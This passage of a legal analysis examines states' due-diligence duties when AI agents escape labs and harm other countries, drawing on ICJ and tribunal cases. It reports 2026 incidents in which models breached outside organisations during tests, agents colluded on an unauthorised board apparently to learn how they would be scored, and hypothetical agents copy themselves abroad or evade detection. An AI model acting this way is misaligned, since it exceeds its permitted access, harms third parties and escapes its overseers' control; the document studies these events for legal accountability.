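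A would find it harder than Yugoslavia to argue that it lacked the capacity to act. Yugoslavia had influence over an army in another country, whereas A has legal authority over a laboratory on its own soil and can send an inspector there. A also could not justify doing nothing by proving that a shutdown order would have come too late, although such proof might reduce what it owes B.

The Court said that it was not setting a doctrine for every treaty with a duty of prevention, or deciding whether states have a general duty to prevent wrongs by others. Yugoslavia was also under two 1993 orders from the Court, one of which required it to ensure that armed units under its influence committed no genocide. B therefore cannot present the Srebrenica judgment as a ruling about laboratories. But B can point out that the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change cited the judgment's passage on judging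 diligence by the concrete facts.

### Supervising private companies

A private company may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors it. Article 139 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, as quoted in *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019), gives states "the responsibility to ensure" that such companies follow the rules. In its 2011 opinion, *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area*, ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber read "ensure" as a duty to make the best possible efforts, not to guarantee compliance.

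Best efforts are still demanding. The chamber required sponsoring states to pass laws and back them with administrative controls, including active supervision. A contract with the company was not enough. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as knowledge improves. The tribunal took a similar view of fishing fleets in a later opinion for a group of West African states. According to a summary, *Request for Advisory Opinion by SRFC*, due diligence there meant adopting appropriate rules and enforcing them vigilantly.

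Rich and poor sponsors generally owe the same diligence under the 2011 opinion, because companies could otherwise register wherever controls were weakest. The climate opinion makes the standard vary with each state's capabilities. One can reconcile the two by asking whether the state chose to take on the risk, since every country emits greenhouse gases but none has to sponsor a mine. A small state that attracts an AI laboratory with cheap power and light rules has made a choice similar to a sponsor's, so its poverty should excuse less. The comparison is imperfect, because a sponsor formally vouches for its company under a treaty and a state hosting an AI laboratory does not.

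Governments may also have to assess a risk before they allow it and tell neighbouring states about it. Argentina sued Uruguay in 2006 over pulp mills on the river between them. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the ICJ found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to co-operate with Argentina and a joint river commission, but had not breached its substantive duties to protect the environment when it authorised the larger mill. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform the commission before issuing the first permits, and the court held that information from the companies could not replace information from the state.

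The Court based the duty to inform on that treaty, but it based the duty to assess risks on general international law as well. The American Society of International Law regards this as a significant step forward. If industrial works may cause significant harm across a border, a state that has not had their environmental impact assessed has not been diligent. The Court left each state to decide in its own law what the assessment must contain.

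Suppose A's laboratory publishes a frank blog post about the escape. Under the reasoning in *Pulp Mills*, A could not treat the post as its own warning to B. The post may also reach B's hospitals too late or leave out information their engineers need.

### Does a risk have to become harm?

The Court's climate opinion of July 2025 is the fullest recent statement of due diligence, and the judges were unanimous on every operative point. Jutta Brunnée's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) summarises its main points. The care a state must take depends on the probability and seriousness of the harm. Courts determine the standard objectively, so a government's sincere belief that it did enough is no defence. What is appropriate depends partly on scientific knowledge and international standards, and changes as they develop.

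Under the opinion, a state may also be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. B would likewise have to argue that A failed to take such measures to control the laboratory. A state cannot excuse itself because many other states and companies contribute to the same danger, so A could not defend itself by pointing to equally careless laboratories elsewhere.

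The Court's two leading authorities differ on whether a state can breach a duty of prevention when no harm has occurred. In 2007 the Court said that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. In 2025 it said that failing to protect the climate may be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not". The statements differ because they concern different obligations, and neither settles the question for AI.

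In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, Sulyok (2025) argues that states must prevent foreseeable risks as well as harm from another new technology, the cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. Writing two months before the climate opinion, she acknowledged that no judgment had yet found a breach without material harm. The opinion does not change that, because an advisory opinion decides no dispute. B does not need the wider rule because its hospital has already been damaged, but the rule would matter to a neighbour that wanted A to regulate its laboratories before an accident.

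Sulyok also leaves open whether a state must take as much care over research as over deployment. Less care over research would make sense for most technologies, since a small experiment usually does less damage than a finished product in wide use. That reasoning is weaker for AI agents, which can escape during a test, when the developer may have removed safeguards to see what the system can do.

### What diligence would mean for an AI laboratory

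None of these cases required a government to license laboratories. For AI, they suggest a few practical measures. Which of them A chooses matters less than whether, together, they let officials see a serious danger and act on it.

Without incident reports, A may not learn of an escape until B tells it. Requiring laboratories to report escapes and near misses costs little and does not involve monitoring the public's computers. Without such a rule, A can still say that it did not know, but the test in the Srebrenica judgment also covers what a state should normally have learned. It would be odd if a government could limit what it should have known by choosing not to require reports.

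Testing rules are the nearest equivalent to an environmental impact assessment. They would have to apply before the dangerous run, because an agent could escape in training, before any pre-sale assessment took place. The laboratory could do the assessment itself, as mill operators often do, provided that officials reviewed it and could reject it. Security rules would cover physical and technical safeguards, such as keeping hacking tests off the open internet, recording what the agents do and having a person watch them.

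A state can enforce these measures together through a licence, which it can refuse or withdraw. Licensing causes delay, and officials may license the wrong things. Registration and reporting are probably enough for ordinary models, but the case for prior approval is strong when a laboratory intends to switch off the safeguards of an agent skilled at breaking into computers.

The *Alabama* award is most relevant to the power to order a shutdown. State A needs a legal basis for stopping a run and someone on duty who can use it, including at weekends. Cutting off an agent may mean closing cloud accounts as well as instructing the laboratory. An order to the laboratory may achieve very little if the agent has copied itself elsewhere or the laboratory has published the model for download. State A would then have to defend its earlier conduct, as Britain did once the *Alabama* was at sea.

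Lastly, A must warn B once it knows of the danger, and the warning should contain enough technical detail for B to act on it. This measure has the firmest legal support because of *Corfu Channel*. It is also the least expensive, and a poor state can afford it as easily as a rich one.

### What governments could still claim not to know

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion by what it called an autonomous AI agent system. According to Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, OpenAI announced a few days later that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of hacking skills, for which it had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

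METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July. For about a week, OpenAI did not know what its system had done, and Hugging Face was defending itself against an attacker it could not identify. Hugging Face could not use commercial American models to investigate, because their safeguards blocked work that looked like hacking, so it used open Chinese models. A rule requiring developers to monitor their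 tests in real time and report at once would have helped Hugging Face considerably.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that three of the company's models had broken into real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April. The public heard of the earliest breach about three months after it happened. Together with the British test runs, these cases involved two leading developers and a government institute, so it is difficult to attribute the problem to one company's bad luck.

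Vinh Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who spent decades in American national security, told Hendrix that specialists had expected such an incident before July and "just didn't know where and when". He mentioned the UK institute's tests of autonomy as one source of that knowledge. But he is one expert speaking with hindsight, and ministers may not have known what specialists expected. His account is reasonable evidence against the United Kingdom, whose own institute ran the tests, and weaker evidence against a government without such an institute.

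Since July, a government that hosts an advanced laboratory can no longer claim ignorance of the general danger. It can still say that it did not know about a particular agent, which may defeat a claim that relies on *Corfu Channel*. The standard from Srebrenica is easier for B to meet, because it requires only that A was aware of a serious risk. B would still need to show that the risk was serious at this laboratory, perhaps because it was running hacking tests with reduced safeguards. News that agents sometimes escape would not be enough to make A aware of a serious risk at every software firm in its territory.

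The Hugging Face attack would be a poor basis for a claim between states, since both companies are American. It matters legally because of what other governments learned from it.

### Existing laws as evidence

A government accused of carelessness will cite its laws. A law is good evidence of diligence if it covers the danger and officials enforce it.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is the most substantial example. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It can demand information, evaluate a model, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and require the developer to restrict,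 withdraw or recall the model.

The Act has gaps where an escape is most likely. It generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an agent that escapes during a test of an unreleased model. It also defines systemic risk by the effect on the Union's own market and public, so its safeguards protect a neighbour outside the Union only incidentally. A member state that relied on the Act in a dispute with that neighbour would need to show what else it had done about pre-release testing.

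In the United States, individual states have legislated first. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework, assess the risks of using their models internally and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident mainly when somebody dies or is injured, so a laboratory might not have to report that its agent had shut down a hospital's appointment system. The law does not empower the state to order a shutdown. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's law, the RAISE Act, applies from 1 January 2027.

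The United States could cite these laws in an international dispute, even though individual states passed them. But President Trump's December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court would weaken that argument. The federal government also has means of its own. Hendrix notes that export-control directives constrained Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models before the company released them. A government that can hold back a named model for national security reasons has some capacity to act when the danger is to foreigners.

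On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary and commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures are useful, and if the companies keep their word, they may do more good than a law that nobody enforces. But they are weaker evidence of the state's own diligence, because a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber would not accept even a binding contract in place of laws and supervision.

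China regulates more heavily, but mostly to address other dangers. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require security assessments for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its service. They do not apply to organisations that develop such systems without offering them to the public in China, so an internal test may again escape the rules. Chinese companies also publish powerful models that anyone can run. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Hendrix that such models have fewer guardrails when people install them on their own machines, and that China has sent unclear signals about whether it will keep allowing this. Once people abroad have downloaded a model, a Chinese order to suspend the service does not help a victim there.

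### The case against a permissive state

Suppose A has no binding rules on AI tests, receives no reports and has no legal power to stop a run. It relies on promises from its laboratories. The escape at the hospital happens in November 2026.

B would first argue that the law requires little. B need not prove that A chose the wrong regulations, because A chose none. The danger was serious, since the laboratory was testing an agent on intrusion, and the July disclosures had made public what such tests can lead to. A had only a handful of laboratories to supervise. Other governments had already adopted reporting rules and powers of recall, so these were practicable. Under the *Alabama* award, A cannot plead a lack of legal power, and the seabed opinion suggests that it cannot leave supervision to private promises. A did not assess the risk, although *Pulp Mills* would require an assessment for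 a mill. The climate opinion treats the failure to regulate private companies as a wrong in its own right.

This argument is strong because it does not depend on hindsight or on technical disputes about which barrier would have held. In the Srebrenica judgment, the court found against a state that could not show it had taken any initiative. A government that had passed an imperfect law would be in a much better position than one that had passed none, even if the same agent had escaped from the same laboratory.

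### The case for the permissive state

A would answer that B built its standard from rules that A never accepted for AI. The *Alabama* rules came from a special treaty about neutrality, the seabed rules bind states that sponsor mining companies, and the Court expressly said that its genocide judgment was not a general doctrine. Impact assessments belong to environmental law. A would also cite the *Tallinn Manual* and the governments that deny any binding duty in cyberspace.

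A could add that due diligence leaves the choice of means to the state. A has criminal laws against hacking, courts in which victims can sue, and perhaps an institute that tests models by agreement with their developers. The stricter jurisdictions do not supply a clear benchmark either. The European Act largely leaves out testing before release, and California's law gives nobody the power to stop a model. A would argue that if even the most active regulators' rules might not cover an escape from an internal test, there is no common standard that A violates by lacking such rules.

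A could also defend itself on the facts. By the autumn of 2026 governments had seen unauthorised access, malicious code and deception, but no published incident had disabled a hospital and put patients at risk. A might argue that it began preparing legislation in August and that three months is a short time to pass a law on an unfamiliar technology. A's bad estimate of the risk would then be the sort of error of judgment that Cockburn distinguished from negligence.

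A's best defence is the one about time, though it weakens with every month and does not explain why A failed to use the powers it had. The argument from gaps in other countries' laws is less persuasive, because common practice is only evidence of what care requires, and a whole industry can be careless. A's point about borrowed rules is a good answer to a claim that it should have licensed laboratories or approved each test in advance. It is a much weaker answer to a complaint that A had no arrangements for learning of an escape or stopping one. Without those arrangements A could not meet even the narrow duty in *Corfu Channel*, and they would have cost it very little.

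## Which state is the host when developer, servers and copies are in different countries?

In the original hospital case, A was the only possible host, because the laboratory, its computers and its staff were all there. Commercial AI is often spread across countries. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains, since firms develop, train and run a single system in several countries. An American company might train an agent on rented machines in Finland and pay a firm in Israel to test it. If the agent then disables a hospital in B, each government involved can say that another should have stopped it.

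### Territory, jurisdiction and control

As a starting point, the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (the Prevention Articles) define the "State of origin" as the state on whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, people plan or carry out the risky activity. That state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. States use the same links in other texts, including the Rio Declaration.

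Territory is the simplest link, since only the state where a building stands may send police into it or cut off its power. Jurisdiction is legal authority over people and things, and it can extend beyond a state's borders, for example to ships flying its flag on the high seas and companies registered under its law. Control includes power held without legal title. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was occupying illegally, the ICJ said that physical control of a territory, whoever holds the title, is the basis of liability for acts affecting other states. A government that allowed a data centre to run on land it had annexed therefore could not deny responsibility for resulting harm to other states on the ground that it lacked title to the land.

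This kind of control is different from the ICJ's "effective control" test for attribution. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights used the same phrase in 2017 to decide whether a state owes human rights duties to people harmed abroad. In the passage that Braenden (2023) quotes, those people come under the jurisdiction of the state of origin when it has "effective control over the activities that caused the damage". The court assumed that a state can usually prevent what happens on its own territory. Braenden thought this reasoning might inform the European Court of Human Rights, though it was not binding there. Six months later the European Court took a narrower view of jurisdiction.

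More than one state can be the state of origin. The definition covers both planning an activity and carrying it out, so the country where engineers design a test and the country where the servers run it may both qualify. According to the Commission's commentary, states with concurrent jurisdiction must each comply, jointly where appropriate. The *Alabama* took on its guns in the Portuguese Azores, but Britain was still responsible for letting the ship leave Liverpool.

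### What each country could know and do

The state where the developer has its seat is usually best placed to learn of the danger. It can require reports, question staff and order the laboratory to end a run, even on servers abroad, but it has less power if the agent has locked the laboratory out or the laboratory has published the model. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. The firm's liability for bad advice is relatively clear, while the American developer's is unsettled. Although Tran is writing about compensation by companies, a similar point applies to governments. Once people in another country have chosen to run the model, their government has a better chance of stopping them than the developer's government does.

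The state where the data centre stands can seize the machines, but it will seldom know what customers run on them. Under *Corfu Channel*, the presence of the machines on its territory does not by itself prove that it knew how they were being used. In advance, this state can reasonably do little more than give some authority the power to suspend an account quickly and make sure that other governments know whom to call.

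The cloud provider may have its headquarters in another country. That country can order the company to close an account anywhere in the world, and may be able to obtain the records too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider stores abroad. It is much less clear that the home state has to use these powers. The commentary to the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights says that human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids it. The home state also cannot send officers to the data centre without permission, and a local subsidiary may own the building.

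An outside contractor can have more control over the test than the developer, because it builds the environment and decides whether the agent can reach the internet. If the contractor's staff run the test from their own country, that country is a host by territory. That country can inspect the contractor as A could inspect the laboratory, though it may not know that the contractor does this kind of work.

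Transit states, whose networks only carry the agent's traffic, have the weakest connection to the agent. Data travels in packets, often encrypted, whose route can change from one moment to the next. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes the view that a transit state owes diligence only if it knows of a sufficiently harmful operation and can feasibly end it. If it blocks the traffic, the packets will probably take another route. Similarly, a 1907 Hague convention on the laws of war does not require neutral countries to stop warring parties from using their telegraph cables. A transit state that discovers an attack can still warn the victim, but there is little reason to expect more.

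A country to which the agent has copied itself may have had as little warning as B. It did not license the laboratory or invite the data centre, so there is little it should have done beforehand. Once someone gives it the server's address, however, it may be the only state that can lawfully remove the machine.

### The tests at Irregular

Several incidents in 2026 show how hard it can be to identify the host. In early August, Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service during a cybersecurity test. According to Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Meta blamed Irregular, a testing company, for accidentally giving the model internet access, and said Irregular had told it about the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents involving the same firm.

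Google followed in September. Its Gemini model had entered three outside websites in May, as Reuters reported in *Google's AI service hacked three companies in a first for Gemini* (The Jerusalem Post). The model guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time and that the company had made sure the three organisations knew.

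Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the trouble to one exercise, which tested whether a model could help a dishonest employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a company name that happened to match a real domain. With internet access, some models attacked the real company. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that the firm has not given a total number of incidents.

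Meta and Google are American. Griffin and Metz describe Irregular as based in Tel Aviv, and Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* calls it an Israeli firm with 50 employees, but Irregular (2025) announced its funding from San Francisco. These sources don't establish where the company is registered or where the engineers who set up the exercise were working. The companies have not said where the servers were or which organisations Meta's and Google's models entered, so nobody outside these companies can tell whether the harm crossed a border.

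The United States was a host in at least one sense, because it has jurisdiction over Meta and Google. Israel was probably another, through Irregular. Neither government is likely to have known much at the time. Even the developers heard from Irregular only in late July, more than two months after Gemini's break-ins. Google told The Guardian it had seen no need for a public statement because its model had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. A government that relied on the news would have learned of the break-ins in September.

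Even an inspection might have missed the problem, because each company knew only part of the arrangement. Omer Nevo, a founder of Irregular, told Globes that in one of Anthropic's incidents Irregular could not see the instructions Anthropic had given its model. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. An inspector in Tel Aviv could have found the open connection, and one in San Francisco could have read the instructions, but neither would have seen that the two conflicted. Both countries should require the developer and contractor to agree on the setup in writing before a test. Irregular now says it will work out such a process with its customers.

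On the published facts, neither state seems to have broken a duty. Both are among the governments that have questioned whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace.

### Making cloud companies watch for danger

Since governments often cannot see what runs in a data centre, some researchers want the companies that rent out computing power to monitor it for them. *From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 paper by Luo, connects this idea with due diligence. A state that owes diligence would meet part of its duty by regulating these companies. It could require them to identify customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity, and suspend or restrict access in particular cases. Luo does not claim that the companies themselves owe international duties.

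A provider's burden would grow with the likelihood and gravity of the harm, and with the provider's knowledge, control over the infrastructure and influence over the customer. A government could therefore demand more from a company renting out a vast training cluster than from a small firm hosting websites.

Luo calls the central claim modest. It applies only where a state already owes diligence, so a government that denies the duty can reject it. Luo is concerned mainly with "grey-zone" operations, in which someone deliberately uses AI to put pressure on another state without crossing the threshold of force or prohibited intervention. Identity checks are useful against a customer who uses a false name, but they help much less in an accident, where the customer is a well-known laboratory with a good reason to use the servers.

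The Irregular tests illustrate how hard it can be for a cloud provider to detect a real attack. A cloud company that examined them would have seen a security firm simulating attacks, which is the firm's ordinary business. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of its models' legitimate attacks as problematic, so a provider with less information could hardly have picked out the real ones. Large developers such as Google and Meta also own data centres and need not rent from anyone.

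Luo's strongest measures for an escape are record-keeping and suspension. Records could show which outside systems an agent had reached and where it had copied itself. Suspension could stop a copy that was paying for a server with stolen money, if the host state's law let the company act on a credible warning. Both measures work after an escape has begun, when uncertainty about the customer's purpose matters less.

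### Several responsible states

Under Article 47 of the ILC Articles, where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible. The injured state cannot recover more than its total loss, and a state that pays may have a claim against the others. If A and C ran a joint testing institute whose agent unlawfully attacked B, the attack would be the conduct of both, so B could claim from A alone.

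Nauru sued Australia in the ICJ over phosphate mining on the island, which Australia had administered jointly with New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Australia objected to being sued alone, but in 1992 the Court allowed the main claims to proceed, and Australia settled the following year. The Court will still refuse a case if it would first have to decide whether a state that is not a party acted unlawfully. B can usually avoid this problem by basing its claim against each host on that host's own failure.

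Article 47 does not fit most AI cases with several hosts. If A failed to supervise the laboratory and D failed to switch off the copy, they committed separate wrongs that contributed to the same damage. The Commission's commentary compares this to several states polluting one river, where each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations. It gives little guidance on how to divide compensation among them.

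*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) addresses this gap by proposing that states share responsibility when their wrongful acts, whether joint or separate, contribute to an "indivisible injury", meaning one that cannot be split between them. Under this proposal, each state must make full reparation unless its contribution was negligible, and a state that does so may then seek recourse from the others. Each must also ensure that the others meet their obligations, which goes well beyond anything in Article 47.

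The drafters, who include Boutin, based their principles on existing law but deliberately did not separate settled rules from new ones. B can therefore cite the principles in argument, but not as binding law. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020) criticises the principles for overcomplicating matters. But that criticism concerns a single wrongful act by several states, and in AI cases separate failures are more likely.

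In its 2022 judgment on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the ICJ said that one state may sometimes have to repair all the damage to which several actors contributed, while in other situations a court should divide responsibility among them. It gave no general formula for choosing between the two approaches.

### Three hosts and one hospital

Suppose now that the laboratory is in A and rents servers in C. On a Monday its agent escapes, disables B's hospital network and copies itself to a server in D. On Tuesday the cloud company in C closes the laboratory's account, but the copy in D keeps disabling the machines that B's engineers restore. On Wednesday B sends D the server's address and technical evidence. D disconnects the server a week later.

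A had the most to do before the escape, because the laboratory planned the test there and A could have set conditions for it. As soon as A learns of the attack, it must warn B, and diligence would also mean alerting C and D. A should make the laboratory hand over anything that could help them recognise and stop the copy. A may not break into the server in D without D's consent, even with good intentions. If A had no means of learning about the test or halting it, B can argue that A's failure to have such means contributed to the whole outage, including the week in which D did nothing.

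C probably owes B no compensation, because it did not know what the laboratory was running and the cloud company acted within a day. C should still make sure the company preserves its records. The answer would change if C's authorities had received a credible complaint about the account the week before and ignored it. A's supervision of the laboratory might have justified C in checking less in advance, but it would not justify leaving a known attack running.

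D owed nothing specific until B's message arrived, unless it had already seen signs of the attack. After that, how much it must do depends on its means. It may take a day or two to check the evidence before cutting off a customer, and longer if it has few specialists. But disconnecting one identified server does not require much expertise, and A or B could have helped. A week's delay is hard to defend unless D can explain what its officials were doing. D should also copy the server's contents before wiping them, since they may show whether the agent has moved elsewhere.

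B can separate some of the damage by date. D did not cause the cost of the first two days, so only A might have to pay for it, while both could be responsible for losses after the date when D should have acted. If a patient dies in the second week because doctors postponed an operation in the first, that harm cannot be divided by date. Under the Guiding Principles, A and D would each owe full reparation for the death, and whichever paid could seek a contribution from the other. A court that followed the Commission's approach more closely would examine each state's failure separately and might assign them different shares of the reparation.

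The outcome also depends on who owns the server in D. If it belongs to a cloud company headquartered in A, A can order the company to close the copy's account on the first Wednesday without sending anyone abroad. A would then have to explain its delay during the second week, even though the copy was running in another country.

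## What must the injured state prove, and what may it then do?

In the example with three hosts, B knew which laboratory had lost the agent and where the copy was running. A real victim may start with only a failed network and a list of internet addresses. To bring a claim against A, B must generally prove the facts it relies on, including where the agent came from, what it did, what A's officials knew or should have known, and what they failed to do. If B seeks compensation, it must also prove that A's failure caused the damage.

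### Inferring what a government knew

In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ (1949) held that a state's control over its territory does not shift the burden of proof. But because a victim often cannot obtain direct proof of events inside another state's borders, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inferences from facts. It also said that a state asked for an explanation cannot merely plead ignorance and may, up to a point, have to describe how it used the means it had to investigate.

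The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". The Court drew some of them from Albania's behaviour. Albanian guns had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946, and the government insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass, so it was clearly watching the strait. In two telegrams to the UN that November, Albania protested about British ships but not about the minefield, although laying mines without its consent would have been a much more serious violation of its sovereignty. Greece appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania did not.

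The Court's experts then tested what the lookouts could have noticed. On a moonless evening in January 1949, a blacked-out motor ship 27 metres long sailed past the lookout post at St George's Monastery. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore.

B could build a similar case against A. Suppose A's cybersecurity agency blocked the agent's known addresses on A's government networks on Sunday, and B's hospital systems failed on Monday. The block would be strong evidence that A knew of the danger in time to warn B. A's conduct afterwards could also count against it, for example if it complained about B's accusations but never sent anyone to question the laboratory.

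In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, Sergei Krylov, the Soviet member of the Court, doubted that indirect evidence of the kind before the Court could establish a state's responsibility, because such a finding affects the state's honour. The danger is real, since officials in B could mistake confusion in A for concealment. But if courts refused all indirect evidence, a state could escape responsibility by keeping its files closed, so it is better to require that inferences exclude reasonable doubt.

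B needs stronger proof for graver accusations. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ (2007) required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, including for attribution, and rejected Bosnia's argument for the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). For Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The Court has not set one standard for ordinary breaches, but accusing A's regulator of carelessness is much less serious than accusing A of attacking a hospital, so B has a practical reason to prefer the milder claim.

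B would also have to show that A took no proper precautions, and it is hard to prove that something did not happen. The ICJ recognised a similar difficulty in *Diallo* (2010), a case about a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. It said that a claimant generally need not prove that officials failed to follow a required procedure, because the authority can usually produce documents showing that they followed it. By the same reasoning, once B has presented a credible case, A should produce any inspection reports and orders it has.

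### Evidence that belongs to a company

The victim will usually hold some of the evidence. According to Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality*, an article on how small cyber incidents can add up to a legal wrong, the agent that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, too many for human analysts to examine alone. Records of such actions can show what an agent did and when, but not what instructions it had, whether anyone was watching it, or whether the developer had warned its government.

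It may also be hard to discover where an agent came from. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), participants in a workshop of lawyers and technical specialists observed that AI tools can rewrite their own code to avoid detection. Just Security adds that agents may each develop their own way of operating, making incidents harder to connect. Hugging Face learned who was responsible when OpenAI announced it. If a developer stays silent, B may be unable to identify the laboratory, let alone the state.

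The laboratory's logs are the most important missing evidence. They record what the agent did during the run and may include its written reasoning. The model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, are less useful. B's experts could run the model again, but its choices vary from run to run, and the outcome also depends on its tools and instructions. Irregular's exercise produced real attacks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations, so a hundred harmless repetitions would not prove that the agent was harmless the first time. The logs and weights might not show what A's officials knew, so B also needs the correspondence between the laboratory and the government.

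The ICJ has no power over the laboratory, but under Article 49 of its Statute it may ask the governments before it to produce documents and take formal note of a refusal. It has used this power cautiously. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. In the genocide case, Serbia supplied minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, the body that directed the army, with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked for unedited copies, but the Court declined, noting that Bosnia already had extensive material from the Yugoslavia tribunal. The Court did not say that it drew any inference from the missing passages. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh criticised this in his dissent.

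B should therefore not expect the Court to treat a refusal as an admission. But A would find it hard to justify withholding the logs as a company's trade secrets, since it can order a laboratory on its territory to hand over records, and a court can protect confidential passages. The reasoning in *Corfu Channel* supports B here, because A alone can compel production, just as Albania alone controlled its coast. The argument is weaker if a contractor in another country holds the records. In either case B should ask A at once to have the logs preserved, because they may be kept for only a short time.

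The Court also weighs evidence according to its source. It is cautious about material prepared specially for the case or coming from a single source. It prefers records from the time of the events, accounts by people with direct knowledge, and reliable evidence in which a state's representative acknowledges facts unfavourable to that state. Server logs from the night of the attack therefore carry more weight than a forensic report that B commissioned for the lawsuit. A laboratory's published admission that its agent escaped is good evidence of the escape but weak evidence of what A knew, because the laboratory does not speak for A.

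Official investigations carry weight only when they reach findings. The ICJ gave no weight to the inclusion of a charge in a Yugoslavia tribunal indictment, but accepted findings made after a full trial as highly persuasive. It also relied heavily on the UN Secretary-General's 1999 report on Srebrenica because it was prepared carefully and independently from a wide range of sources. News that a regulator had opened an inquiry into a laboratory would therefore hardly help B, but a careful report by independent investigators with access to the logs could help a great deal.

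### Linking the failure to the damage

B is entitled to compensation only for injury that has a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", or link, to A's wrongful act. The Srebrenica judgment shows how demanding this test can be.

Serbia had broken its duty by doing nothing, whether or not an attempt to restrain the Bosnian Serb army would have worked. But the Court would have awarded compensation only if it could conclude with sufficient certainty that the genocide "would in fact have been averted" had Serbia met its obligations, and nobody had shown that Serbia's influence would have been enough. Bosnia therefore received satisfaction, which is reparation for injury that money does not make good, in this case the Court's declaration that Serbia had broken the Genocide Convention.

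The outcome was partly due to how Bosnia argued its case. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*, Bosnia had not explicitly asked for money for the failure to prevent genocide. The judgment records a request for full compensation, but the Court said Bosnia had based it on the claim that Serbia had committed genocide. The decision is still a serious obstacle for B. A state that made no effort can always argue that an effort would have failed, and the less it did, the less evidence there is of what it could have achieved.

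By contrast, the Court's award against Albania covered the damage from the explosions, although Albania had only failed to warn. A lookout post reported the British ships at about 13:00, almost two hours before the *Saumarez* struck a mine, and a warning would very probably have stopped them. The cases differ in how reliably the missing step would have worked, so B's chances of compensation depend on which of A's failures it complains about.

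B's claim for compensation is strongest if A knew of the escape while the agent was still running on the laboratory's machines and could have ordered a shutdown. The link between A's failure and the harm is then nearly as direct as in *Corfu Channel*. The link is a little harder to prove if A's failure was that it did not warn B. B would have to show that its hospitals would have received the warning in time, and that disconnecting their systems or changing passwords would have kept the agent out. The lack of a licensing law or an inspection may be the easiest failure to criticise, but it is harder still to prove that either would have prevented the escape, because the laboratory might have obtained its licence or passed the inspection.

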